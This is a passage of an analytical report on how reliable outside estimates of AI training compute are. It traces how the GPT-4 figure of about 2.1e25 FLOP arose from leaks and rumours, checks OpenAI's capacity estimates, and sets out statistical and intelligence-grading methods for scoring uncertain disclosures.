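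At an MIT event in April, someone asked Altman whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He said it had cost more and didn't elaborate, according to Kundu, in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The $100 million figure came from speculation already circulating, so Altman added only that it was too low. Fortune (2024) reported this fairly, writing that he had "vaguely pegged" the cost at "more than" $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, which warned that its numbers were very rough, turned this lower limit into an estimate by stating that GPT-4 "cost $100 million".

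George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, blogs as geohot. In *A Person of Compute*, posted on 26 April, geohot (2023) proposed measuring computing power in "people", each equal to 64 A100s, and wrote that GPT-4 "was about 100 person-years". That is 56 million A100-hours, or 25,000 A100s running for 93 days. At 34 percent utilization, it comes to 2.1e25 FLOP, so Hotz had more or less published the current estimate over two months before SemiAnalysis did.

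Hotz didn't say in his post where his figure came from. He may have had a good source, but the figure could also be the forum commenter's March guess in different units, since 25,000 chips running for 90 days come to 96 person-years, which most people would round to 100.

### Eight experts of 220 billion parameters

In June, Hotz said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop* that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, which makes 1.76 trillion in total. He was more cautious about the training run, saying that he knew "less about how GPT-4 was trained" and had "some rough numbers on the weights". The hosts warned that this part of the conversation was "mostly rumor".

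The Algorithmic Bridge reported that others in the industry seemed to back up Hotz's claim. Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on Bing, had hinted at a similar design the day before. Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the AI software project PyTorch at Meta, replied to Hotz's claim by saying he had heard the same.

None of the three worked at OpenAI. Parakhin's hint is probably the best evidence, since Microsoft was already using OpenAI's technology in Bing, but he never explicitly confirmed the design. Chintala's reply shows that the rumor was circulating among AI engineers. He and Hotz may well have heard it from the same person, in which case his reply adds almost no evidence.

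In August, KDnuggets' *GPT-4: 8 Models in One; The Secret is Out* (2023) repeated The Algorithmic Bridge's account of these events nearly word for word, so the two articles amount to a single source.

### SemiAnalysis's account

On 10 July 2023, SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", but the free introduction identifies none of them. The figures are behind a paywall, so most people probably know them from a summary that spread on social media.

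| Quantity | Figure in the summary |
|---|---|
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; two handle each token |
| Parameters shared by all tokens | About 55 billion |
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, counting repeats |
| Hardware | About 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | 32 to 36 percent |
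| Training compute | 2.15e25 FLOP |
| Cost of the run | About $63 million, at $1 per A100-hour |

Both of the standard methods reproduce the total. An A100 has a rated speed of 3.12e14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the calculations are:

6 × 280 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens = 2.2e25 FLOP

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12e14 × 0.34 = 2.2e25 FLOP

The two methods probably agree only because somebody derived one result from the other. Two experts of 111 billion parameters each, plus the shared 55 billion, make 277 billion active parameters. With 13 trillion tokens, that gives 2.16e25 FLOP, almost exactly the total in the summary. Dividing 2.16e25 by what 25,000 A100s could do at full speed in 100 days and in 90 days gives 32 percent and 36 percent, which is the stated range of utilization.

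Somebody appears to have calculated the total from the model's size and data, and then the utilization from the total. Multiplying the chips, days and utilization together only reverses the second calculation, so it would give about 2.2e25 FLOP whatever GPT-4's real compute was.

The agreement shows that the hardware and model figures fit together, because they imply an ordinary utilization. Carelessly invented figures could easily have implied 5 percent or 150 percent. But different totals would also have passed this check. If the true number of tokens were 20 trillion, the total would be 3.3e25 FLOP and the utilization 52 percent. With 8 trillion tokens, they would be 1.3e25 FLOP and 21 percent. Readers might have accepted even 21 percent, because the summary already called 32 to 36 percent "extremely low" and blamed it partly on constant hardware failures.

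The summary also contains at least one mistake. It lists about 560 trillion operations to generate one token, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. Either the original article had the wrong unit or somebody introduced the error while copying.

#### From 25,000 chips to 20,000

A year later, in June 2024, SemiAnalysis changed one of the inputs. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) again gave 2.15e25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, but with about 20,000 A100s. Utilization would then have to be about 42 percent. That is possible, since Google reached 46 percent when it trained PaLM, according to *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023). But it isn't extremely low, so there is much less need to explain it by constant failures.

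If SemiAnalysis had calculated the total from the hardware, lowering the chip count by a fifth would have reduced it to 1.7e25. The total stayed the same, which is further evidence that it came from the parameters and tokens. An outsider who starts from the chip count and assumes 34 percent utilization will therefore get a different total depending on which of the two articles they read.

### What a parameter count can confirm

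Hotz described GPT-4 as eight experts with a total of 1.76 trillion parameters, while SemiAnalysis described sixteen experts with a total of about 1.8 trillion. These designs are different, so at least one description is wrong in its details, although people often treat them as the same claim because the totals are close. The details matter for compute estimates because only the active parameters count toward compute.

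| Design | Active parameters per token | Training compute with 13 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: two of 16 experts, plus shared parameters | 277 billion | 2.2e25 FLOP |
| Hotz, if one of the eight experts handles each token | 220 billion | 1.7e25 FLOP |
| Hotz, if two of the eight do | 440 billion | 3.4e25 FLOP |
| A model that uses every parameter | 1.76 trillion | 1.4e26 FLOP |

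All four designs have roughly the same total size, but their compute varies eightfold. Hotz also said that GPT-4 performs "16 inferences", and 16 is the number of experts in SemiAnalysis's version. Perhaps both versions are slightly garbled forms of one leak, though that is only a guess.

The same limitation applies to the slide Jensen Huang showed at Nvidia's conference in March 2024, which included a model labeled "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts) with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that the slide didn't name GPT-4. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, then posted that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 Blackwells.

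Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips and could plausibly have known GPT-4's size. Fan had been OpenAI's first intern, although presumably years before GPT-4. But SemiAnalysis had published the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters eight months earlier, and someone at Nvidia who needed a realistic example of a huge model could have used that widely quoted figure. According to Windows Report, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure at that point.

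Fan's post is more useful than the slide because it includes a training time and a number of chips. If a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, then 2,000 of them running for 90 days at 30 to 50 percent utilization would perform 1.2e25 to 1.9e25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.3e25 to 3.9e25 in 8-bit. The estimate of 2.15e25 falls between the two ranges and is close to both. This isn't independent confirmation, because Nvidia's staff needed a figure for the total compute to calculate the training time, and they may have used SemiAnalysis's.

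### Does the cost fit?

OpenAI's spending provides a rougher check. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the final run took about 57 million A100-hours. That would have cost $57 million at $1 an hour, slightly less than the summary's $63 million. In January 2023 Patel had given $1.50 as a typical price for large clusters, which would raise the cost to $86 million. The run alone could have cost more than $100 million only if OpenAI paid over $1.75 an hour or used more chip time than SemiAnalysis estimated.

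It's more likely that Altman was including other costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated GPT-4's cost in several ways:

- $40 million for electricity and the loss in value of the hardware during the final run
- $90 million for hardware over the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts
- $800 million to buy the hardware

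Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the full development cost of the four models they examined closely, and staff made up most of the rest. At those shares, developing GPT-4 would have cost about $140 million to $190 million. Altman's "more than" $100 million is consistent with both that range and the $800 million figure, so it can't be used to tell whether the training run cost $60 million or twice that. Cottier and colleagues also took their data on training runs from Epoch's database, so their cost estimates are not a separate check on Epoch's figure for GPT-4.

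A leaked spending projection also gives an upper limit. *Report on Frontier Model Training* quotes the projection, which had OpenAI spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. Spending all of that on one training run, at $1 per GPU-hour and 34 percent utilization, would have bought about 1.6e26 FLOP. A figure of 1e27 is therefore very hard to believe, but 5e25 is possible.

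### How far to trust the figure

The best argument for the estimate is that SemiAnalysis seems to have had real sources. In January 2023, weeks before GPT-4's release, Patel promised paying readers an account of specific techniques OpenAI would use in the model. Patel and Wong later wrote that this article had revealed GPT-4's architecture "at a high-level". If the article did describe a mixture of experts, SemiAnalysis can't have taken the idea from the rumors of June 2023.

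Patel and Wong also argued from public facts. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed for 6 cents per thousand tokens. An ordinary model with a trillion parameters would be too slow even on eight H100s, because the chips have to load every parameter from memory for each new token. So if GPT-4 was that large, it had to leave most of its parameters unused on any given token. This is a good reason to believe GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, but we can't infer from it how long OpenAI trained the model or on how much text.

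Nobody has offered a rival figure with comparable detail. Some people believed that OpenAI had used only 10,000 A100s, but at 40 percent utilization those would reach the same total in about 200 days, so the smaller number of chips doesn't change the estimate unless the length of the run is also known. The best-documented comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8e25 FLOP. Patel and Nishball ranked it at roughly GPT-4's level. Developers had learned to get more from their compute by 2024, so GPT-4 might have needed more than a later model of equal quality. Still, a total that is a low multiple of 1e25 is believable.

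The weakest input is the token count of 13 trillion. Hotz, Chintala and Huang did not give one, so half of the calculation depends on SemiAnalysis alone. The chip count seems to have more support, but SemiAnalysis later reduced it, and a bank's note about another model had given the same figure of 25,000 before SemiAnalysis published.

Epoch AI bases its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP on secondhand reporting and labels it Speculative, which implies a range of about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. That range is wider than the evidence requires, and about 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP seems more reasonable. Even the narrower range is too wide to use GPT-4 as ground truth for checking whether an estimate for another model is off by a factor of two.

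In mid-2025 Epoch AI's list still based its GPT-4 estimate on the training hardware and the length of the run, but neither the list nor the documentation includes the estimate's date or the reporting behind it. If Epoch used SemiAnalysis's figures for chips, days and utilization, its total would necessarily match SemiAnalysis's. If Epoch's estimate is older, it may have relied on the same talk of 25,000 chips as the forum commenter. In either case the two totals are not clearly independent, although *Report on Frontier Model Training* refers to GPT-4's compute "as estimated by Epoch and Semianalysis", which suggests two separate estimates.

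By 13 July 2023, three days after SemiAnalysis's article, Andy Matuschak's note *GPT-4* (2023) already gave 2.1e25, without an uncertainty range, as the answer to the study question "GPT-4 FLOPs?"

### Estimates built on GPT-4's

For some uses of the figure, an error would matter little. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes a run of 1e29 FLOP as 5,000 times larger than GPT-4, which assumes GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP. If it took 4e25, the multiple would be 2,500, but the forecast of 1e29 would stay the same because it is based on chips and power.

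Epoch AI also searched for other models above 1e25 FLOP by looking for those whose test scores at least matched the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. An error in GPT-4's compute estimate would matter little to this search, because the scores only determined which models Epoch examined more closely.

Epoch imputed 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores and added that the model was "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4". The entry doesn't explain how this was known. The 1.6e25 estimate and the 2.1e25 estimate for GPT-4 don't support each other, because knowing that two models used similar compute doesn't establish how much either used. If both had taken 4e25, they would still be similar, and the benchmark estimate would be 2.5 times too low, an error well within the method's usual range.

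Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 also traces back to GPT-4. Epoch gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a likely range of 1e25 to 4e25, "similar to GPT-4", and worked upwards from that to a range of 5e25 to 2e26 for Opus 4. Amodei's remark about Sonnet's cost gives the Sonnet range some separate support. Without that support, an error in GPT-4's figure could affect the estimate for a model released more than two years later.

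Inflection-2.5 is the hardest case to trace, because its developers never said which figure for GPT-4 they used to get their "40%". If they used SemiAnalysis's 2.15e25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 took 8.6e24 FLOP, less than Inflection-2's 1.0e25. Developers sometimes get a better model from less compute. But if Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch assumed, then Inflection was using a figure of at least 2.5e25 for GPT-4, unless it rounded the 40%.

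Better information about GPT-4 could therefore make the estimate for Inflection-2.5 worse. If OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had taken 4e25 FLOP, multiplying that figure by 0.4 would raise the estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.6e25, clearly above the EU's threshold, although nothing about Inflection's training run would have changed. If Inflection had started from SemiAnalysis's figure, the right response would be to leave the estimate at 8.6e24 and correct the 40 percent to about 22 percent.

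## Scoring estimates when the disclosures are also uncertain

GPT-4's training compute could plausibly be anywhere from 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, so the difference between another estimate and the usual 2.1e25 figure reflects errors in both. Most disclosures have this problem to some degree. Statistical methods can separate an estimator's errors from errors in the reference figures, but they require more independent sources than researchers usually have for AI compute.

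### Two errors in one gap

Errors in compute estimates are easiest to treat as ratios, which means working in logarithms. If a model took 1e25 FLOP, estimates of 3e25 and 3.3e24 are both off by a factor of three, but the first is 200 percent too high and the second is 67 percent too low. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both errors have the same size, 0.48. Using logarithms also keeps the largest models from dominating the average error.

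On this scale an estimate equals the truth plus an error, and so does a disclosure. Subtracting one from the other cancels the truth and leaves only the two errors. The variance of the gap, a measure of how widely it spreads, is

variance of the gap = σa² + σb² − 2ρσaσb

Here σa and σb are the standard deviations, or typical sizes, of the estimator's errors and the disclosures' errors. The correlation ρ is zero if the errors are independent and close to 1 if the two sources nearly always err in the same direction and by proportional amounts.

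Estimates in Epoch AI's narrowest confidence class have a 90 percent probability of being within a factor of three either way. In a bell curve, 90 percent of errors fall within 1.645 standard deviations, so σa is log10(3), or 0.48, divided by 1.645. That gives 0.29, a typical error of 1.95x. Suppose the disclosures are about twice as precise, with σb at 0.15 and a 90 percent range of a factor of 1.8 either way.

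| Correlation between the errors | Typical gap | Disclosures that fall inside the estimator's 90 percent ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.1x | 86 percent |
| 0.26 | 1.95x | 90 percent |
| 0.9 | 1.5x | Over 99 percent |

The estimator is equally good in all three rows. Noise in the disclosures makes it look worse than it is, and shared sources make it look better. The two effects cancel at a correlation of 0.26, but someone scoring real estimates would not know that this had happened.

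If the errors in the estimates and the disclosures are independent, subtracting the disclosures' variance from the variance of the gap recovers the true error. For the 2.1x gap, subtracting 0.0225 from 0.107 gives an error of 1.95x. When the correlation is 0.9, the same correction makes the result less accurate, because the 1.5x gap already understates the error and the subtraction shrinks it to 1.2x. It is therefore better to find out where the disclosures came from before correcting for their noise.

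### What a third source adds

Scientists who measure the Earth from satellites have a similar problem. They can compare a satellite's wind speeds with buoy readings, for example, but those contain errors too. With a third source, such as a weather model, they can estimate the size of each source's errors without treating any of the three as the truth. They call this method triple collocation.

Vab is the variance of the gap between sources a and b, and likewise for the other pairs. If all the errors are independent, Vab is σa² + σb² and Vac is σa² + σc². Adding them gives two lots of σa², plus σb² + σc², which is exactly Vbc. Therefore

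σa² = ½(Vab + Vac − Vbc)

and the same rearrangement gives the other two. To continue the example, let the third source be a set of estimates based on electricity use, with a typical error of 1.6x.

| | Estimator (a) | Disclosures (b) | Electricity (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True typical error | 1.95x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| Calculated, all errors independent | 1.95x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| Calculated, a and b correlated at 0.9 | 1.6x | Impossible (negative variance) | 1.9x |
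| Calculated, b and c correlated at 0.9 | 2.2x | Impossible (negative variance) | 1.3x |

The electricity estimates score worst in the third row, although they are the only source that doesn't share errors with another. A researcher could easily respond by discarding them.

The negative variance warns that something is wrong. With a milder correlation of 0.5 between the estimator and the disclosures, the calculation gives no such warning and puts the typical error of the disclosures at under 1.1x, which would make leaks and podcast remarks look very accurate.

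Triple collocation also can't detect an error that all three sources share. If each leaves out the later stages of training, all three figures will be too low by a similar factor, and the gaps between them will be the same as if those stages had been included.

The method also needs many cases. With ten models and independent errors, the calculated error for the estimator would typically fall between 1.6x and 2.3x. A dataset of ten closed models with three independent compute figures each would be remarkable, given that 19 of the 27 closed systems in Costa's audit had none.

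### Yes-or-no questions

A regulator may only need to know whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, studied the medical version of this question, where doctors have two imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one to check them against. They used a latent-class method, so called because each patient's true class (ill or healthy) is unobserved.

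Their method requires two groups of patients, with the disease more common in one than in the other. Each of the two tests can miss ill patients and flag healthy ones, so there are four unknown error rates. The share of ill patients in each group is also unknown, which makes six unknowns in total. Sorting a group by both test results gives four counts, three of which are free to vary once the group's size is fixed. The two groups together therefore give six free counts for the six unknowns.

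For compute, the two tests might be benchmark scores and press reports, and the groups might be large and small developers. Suppose benchmark scores correctly flag 90 percent of the models above the line, press reports correctly flag 80 percent, and each wrongly flags 10 percent of the models below it. Suppose also that 70 percent of the large developers' models and 20 percent of the small developers' models are above the line.

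| Flagged as above 10^25 FLOP by | Large developers, per 1,000 models | Small developers, per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 507 | 152 |
| Benchmark scores only | 153 | 108 |
| Press reports only | 83 | 88 |
| Neither | 257 | 652 |

A researcher who treated the press reports as the truth would count 240 models from small developers above the line, 152 of them flagged by benchmark scores. Benchmark imputation would then seem to catch 63 percent of such models, when it actually catches 90 percent. Hui and Walter's method recovers the correct error rates from the eight counts. Only one other set of rates fits the counts, a mirror image in which both sources are usually wrong, and a researcher can normally rule it out.

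The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true answer. This is doubtful for compute, because a model at 1.1e25 FLOP is hard for every source to classify, so the sources will tend to get the same models wrong. Copying is a worse problem, because if the press reports repeat the benchmark estimates, the two never disagree and the method rates both as perfect. The method also assumes that each source is equally accurate for both groups, which would be false if large developers have efficiency tricks that small ones lack.

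Real samples are also small. In mid-2025 Epoch counted 33 models above the threshold and couldn't rule out another 22. Spreading all 55 over eight cells would leave about seven in each.

### OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025

OpenAI's chip stock is one of the few cases in which the same researchers estimated a closed company's compute by two different routes. The case began on 18 January 2026, when Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, published the capacity figures that OpenAI later repeated in its memo to investors, including 0.6 gigawatts for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Friar argued from these figures that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". That claim is useful to a finance chief whose company needs money for more compute. The essay didn't define a gigawatt. Its chart, which Epoch AI reproduced, labels the numbers as year-end values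 and the last one as an estimate.

Epoch AI's power model converts the gigawatts into chips. It starts from 1,900 megawatts and allows for a rounding error of up to 50 megawatts, which matters little for 2025 but is 8 percent of the 2024 figure, and for some error in OpenAI's own total. It assumes the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of equipment power. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s, so a fleet with a larger share of Blackwells gets much more computing from each megawatt.

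The spending model starts instead from OpenAI's reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. Epoch AI used them to infer how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the price of a GPU-hour at the time.

| Year-end | Power model, H100-equivalents | Spending model, H100-equivalents | Gap | Typical gap if the ranges are right and the errors independent |
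|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 1.32x | 1.40x |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 1.06x | 1.33x |

The 2025 results are "virtually identical", as Epoch described them, but the last column, calculated from the gap formula and Epoch's own 90 percent ranges, suggests that some of this agreement was luck. Independent estimates with errors of that size would come within 6 percent of each other about one time in six. The 2024 gap is more typical, so the 2025 match does not show that either model is accurate to 6 percent.

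#### What the two models share

The power and spending models have different main inputs. A company keeps separate records of its electrical capacity and its cloud bills, and an exaggeration in one wouldn't automatically appear in the other. The mix of chips matters a lot to the power model but probably much less to the spending model. Epoch AI's model of Meta uses SemiAnalysis rental prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which is also about $1.30 per H100-equivalent.

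But both figures ultimately come from OpenAI, and both models count chips by their rated 8-bit speed. Both also presumably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might raise the total by around 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most. Both estimates are therefore too low as measures of all the compute that runs OpenAI's models, and their agreement doesn't reveal the shortfall.

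The spending model also includes the billion dollars that Epoch AI added to the 2024 bill by assuming that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years. Removing it and assuming steady growth between the two annual totals lowers the 2024 estimate to about 460,000 and raises the 2025 estimate to about 1.75 million, both closer to the power model's estimates. This is slight evidence against the extra billion, though a modest change in the assumed rental price would have a similar effect on the 2024 figure.

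#### What a gigawatt means

The 1.9 gigawatts could refer to computing equipment or to whole sites. Epoch AI gave the equipment reading a 90 percent chance and the whole-site reading 10 percent. Under the whole-site reading, it divided the power by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. It favored the equipment reading because the industry more often quotes equipment power and because the whole-site reading gives "a surprisingly low H100e figure" of just over one million.

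The second reason makes the match harder to use as evidence. Epoch didn't explain why a million would be surprising. If it was because OpenAI's spending implied more, then the spending data had already influenced the power model, and the agreement between the two models is partly circular. The low figure also seems to require a factor near the top of Epoch's range. With Epoch's usual ratio of 1.3 for the sites it tracks, the whole-site reading gives about 1.3 million, well within the spending model's range.

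The 2025 match is weak evidence on whether a gigawatt refers to the equipment or the whole site. Given Epoch's error ranges, a spending estimate of 1.64 million is only about 1.3 times as likely under the equipment reading as under the whole-site reading with a factor of 1.3, which would move someone from even odds to 56 percent for the equipment reading. The 2024 match is weaker but more informative, because that year's spending estimate was already above the power estimate, and the whole-site reading would widen the gap from 1.3x to 1.7x. This favors the equipment reading by about 2.6 to 1. The two ratios shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent, because the same assumptions about prices and growth affect both years.

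#### Looking for a third source

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 look at first like a good check on its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, slightly more than half of its costs. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development and $6.05 billion was for "cost of revenue", the expense of delivering its products. Together these come to $16.6 billion, about 2 percent more than the reported bill.

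The match is weaker than it looks because the payments probably include Microsoft's revenue share and leave out OpenAI's other suppliers. The research figures also don't match. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute at about $8 billion, half of its total compute spending, but the research payments to Microsoft alone were a third higher. Zitron thinks these payments were most likely for training models. If so, either the reported bill was too low or it divided spending between research and serving customers differently. A true bill of $20 billion would raise the spending-based estimate to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, assuming the same prices and steady growth.

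Nvidia's annual report is another possible source. It states that one "AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI takes to be OpenAI, "contributed to a meaningful amount of our revenue" by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The power model's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would be about 13 percent of the 13 million or more that Epoch estimates Nvidia had sold by then. That share seems meaningful, but 8 or 20 percent would too, so the report doesn't provide a precise third figure. Even with one, triple collocation would need data from far more than two year-ends.

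The match rules out some large errors. If half of the 1.9 gigawatts had existed only in contracts, OpenAI would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and its cloud bills would be hard to explain. A range of 1.2 to 2.3 million is reasonable. But the match doesn't validate an outside estimate. Epoch AI published a power-based estimate of about 1.7 million in May 2026, four months after Friar's essay, and used Friar's number as an input.

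### A scoring procedure

A researcher who wants to score estimates fairly can take the following steps, which put the five conditions for a useful disclosure into practice.

1. **Freeze the estimate.** Save the number, its error range and its date before the disclosure comes out, and keep the original when the estimate changes. The record of Epoch's Trainium2 correction exists only because Epoch did this.
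2. **Trace the source chain.** Follow both figures back to whoever first measured or guessed them. Where the trail ends at an unnamed source, record that instead of filling the gap with a likely candidate.
3. **Match definitions.** Convert both figures to the same quantity, such as equipment power at year-end, and widen the range if the conversion requires a guess.
4. **Treat the disclosure as a range.** Convert both ranges to standard deviations on the log scale, and divide the gap by √(σa² + σb²). If the ranges are honest and the errors independent, the squares of these scores should average about 1. A much higher average means that at least one side was overconfident. A much lower one means that the ranges were too wide or the sources overlapped.
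5. **Count one origin once.** Zitron and the Financial Times both relied on the same audited accounts for OpenAI's costs, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relayed the Financial Times report. All of this is one disclosure, because checking the documents doesn't measure the spending a second time.
6. **Repeat without the weakest sources.** If a method scores well only when the sample includes a podcast remark and two anonymous leaks, the result should say so.

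Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and the figure in the prospectus is $7.33 billion. This is one of the few comparisons to which most of these steps can be applied. In documentation released in September 2026, before the prospectus leaked, Epoch allowed roughly 20 percent either way, for a range of $5.67 to $8.16 billion. With another 5 percent allowed for differences in definition, the gap is about 0.65 of the combined standard deviation. Epoch's range therefore held up well, and it was narrow enough that the estimate could have failed the test.

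The second step matters here because both figures probably come from Anthropic's own books, so comparing them doesn't test how well anyone can estimate the company's spending from outside. The sixth step is impossible because removing the only comparison would leave nothing to score.

A better test may come in January, if OpenAI publishes a new power figure that can be compared with earlier forecasts. In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would grow about fourfold during the year, which would put OpenAI near 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. It also cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company. But Epoch described its estimates as tentative and gave no error range for the growth. Someone would have to add a range and decide which measure of power to use before OpenAI publishes its figure.

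### Grading the source and the figure separately

Intelligence services have long had to record how much they trust reports they can't check. Many, including those of NATO countries, use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the Second World War. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the information, from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means the analyst can't judge. The analyst is supposed to grade the two separately, so that a trusted source doesn't make an implausible claim look better.

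Some of the disclosures about AI compute might receive these grades:

| Disclosure | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 compute spending, from its prospectus | A2 | The company is liable for errors; the earlier reports that agree probably came from the same books |
| OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts | B2 | Friar could know the figure but had a reason to promote it; OpenAI's spending is consistent with it |
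| OpenAI's 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic | C2 | A competitor's guess, though the Indiana campus makes it plausible |
| ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters, from Microsoft researchers | B6 | Competent researchers with no direct knowledge of the number |
| Musk's operational gigawatt in January 2026 | D5 | Satellite images showed far too little cooling |

Separate grades would have helped most in the fourth row, because many readers in 2023 trusted the number as much as they trusted the people who published it.

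Epoch AI gives each entry in its data on AI companies' finances a single label, "Confident" or "Likely", based on both the standing of the source and how specific the report was. It warns that individual entries "should not be considered completely reliable". A single label is easier to use, but a reader can't tell whether an entry was marked "Likely" because an anonymous person gave an exact number or because a named executive gave a vague one. The reader needs to know which, because an anonymous number needs a second source, while a vague remark needs a wider range.

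The Admiralty code also has weaknesses for this purpose. A grade of 1 requires confirmation by independent sources, so an analyst who hasn't traced the source chain may give it to a rumor that three outlets copied from each other. The grades don't indicate the size of an error, so a researcher still has to choose a σb for the gap formula. They also don't cover whether a figure measures the right thing. The leaked $70 billion figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue might have earned a B2, but it was $20 billion too high for anyone who needed revenue by OpenAI's usual definition.
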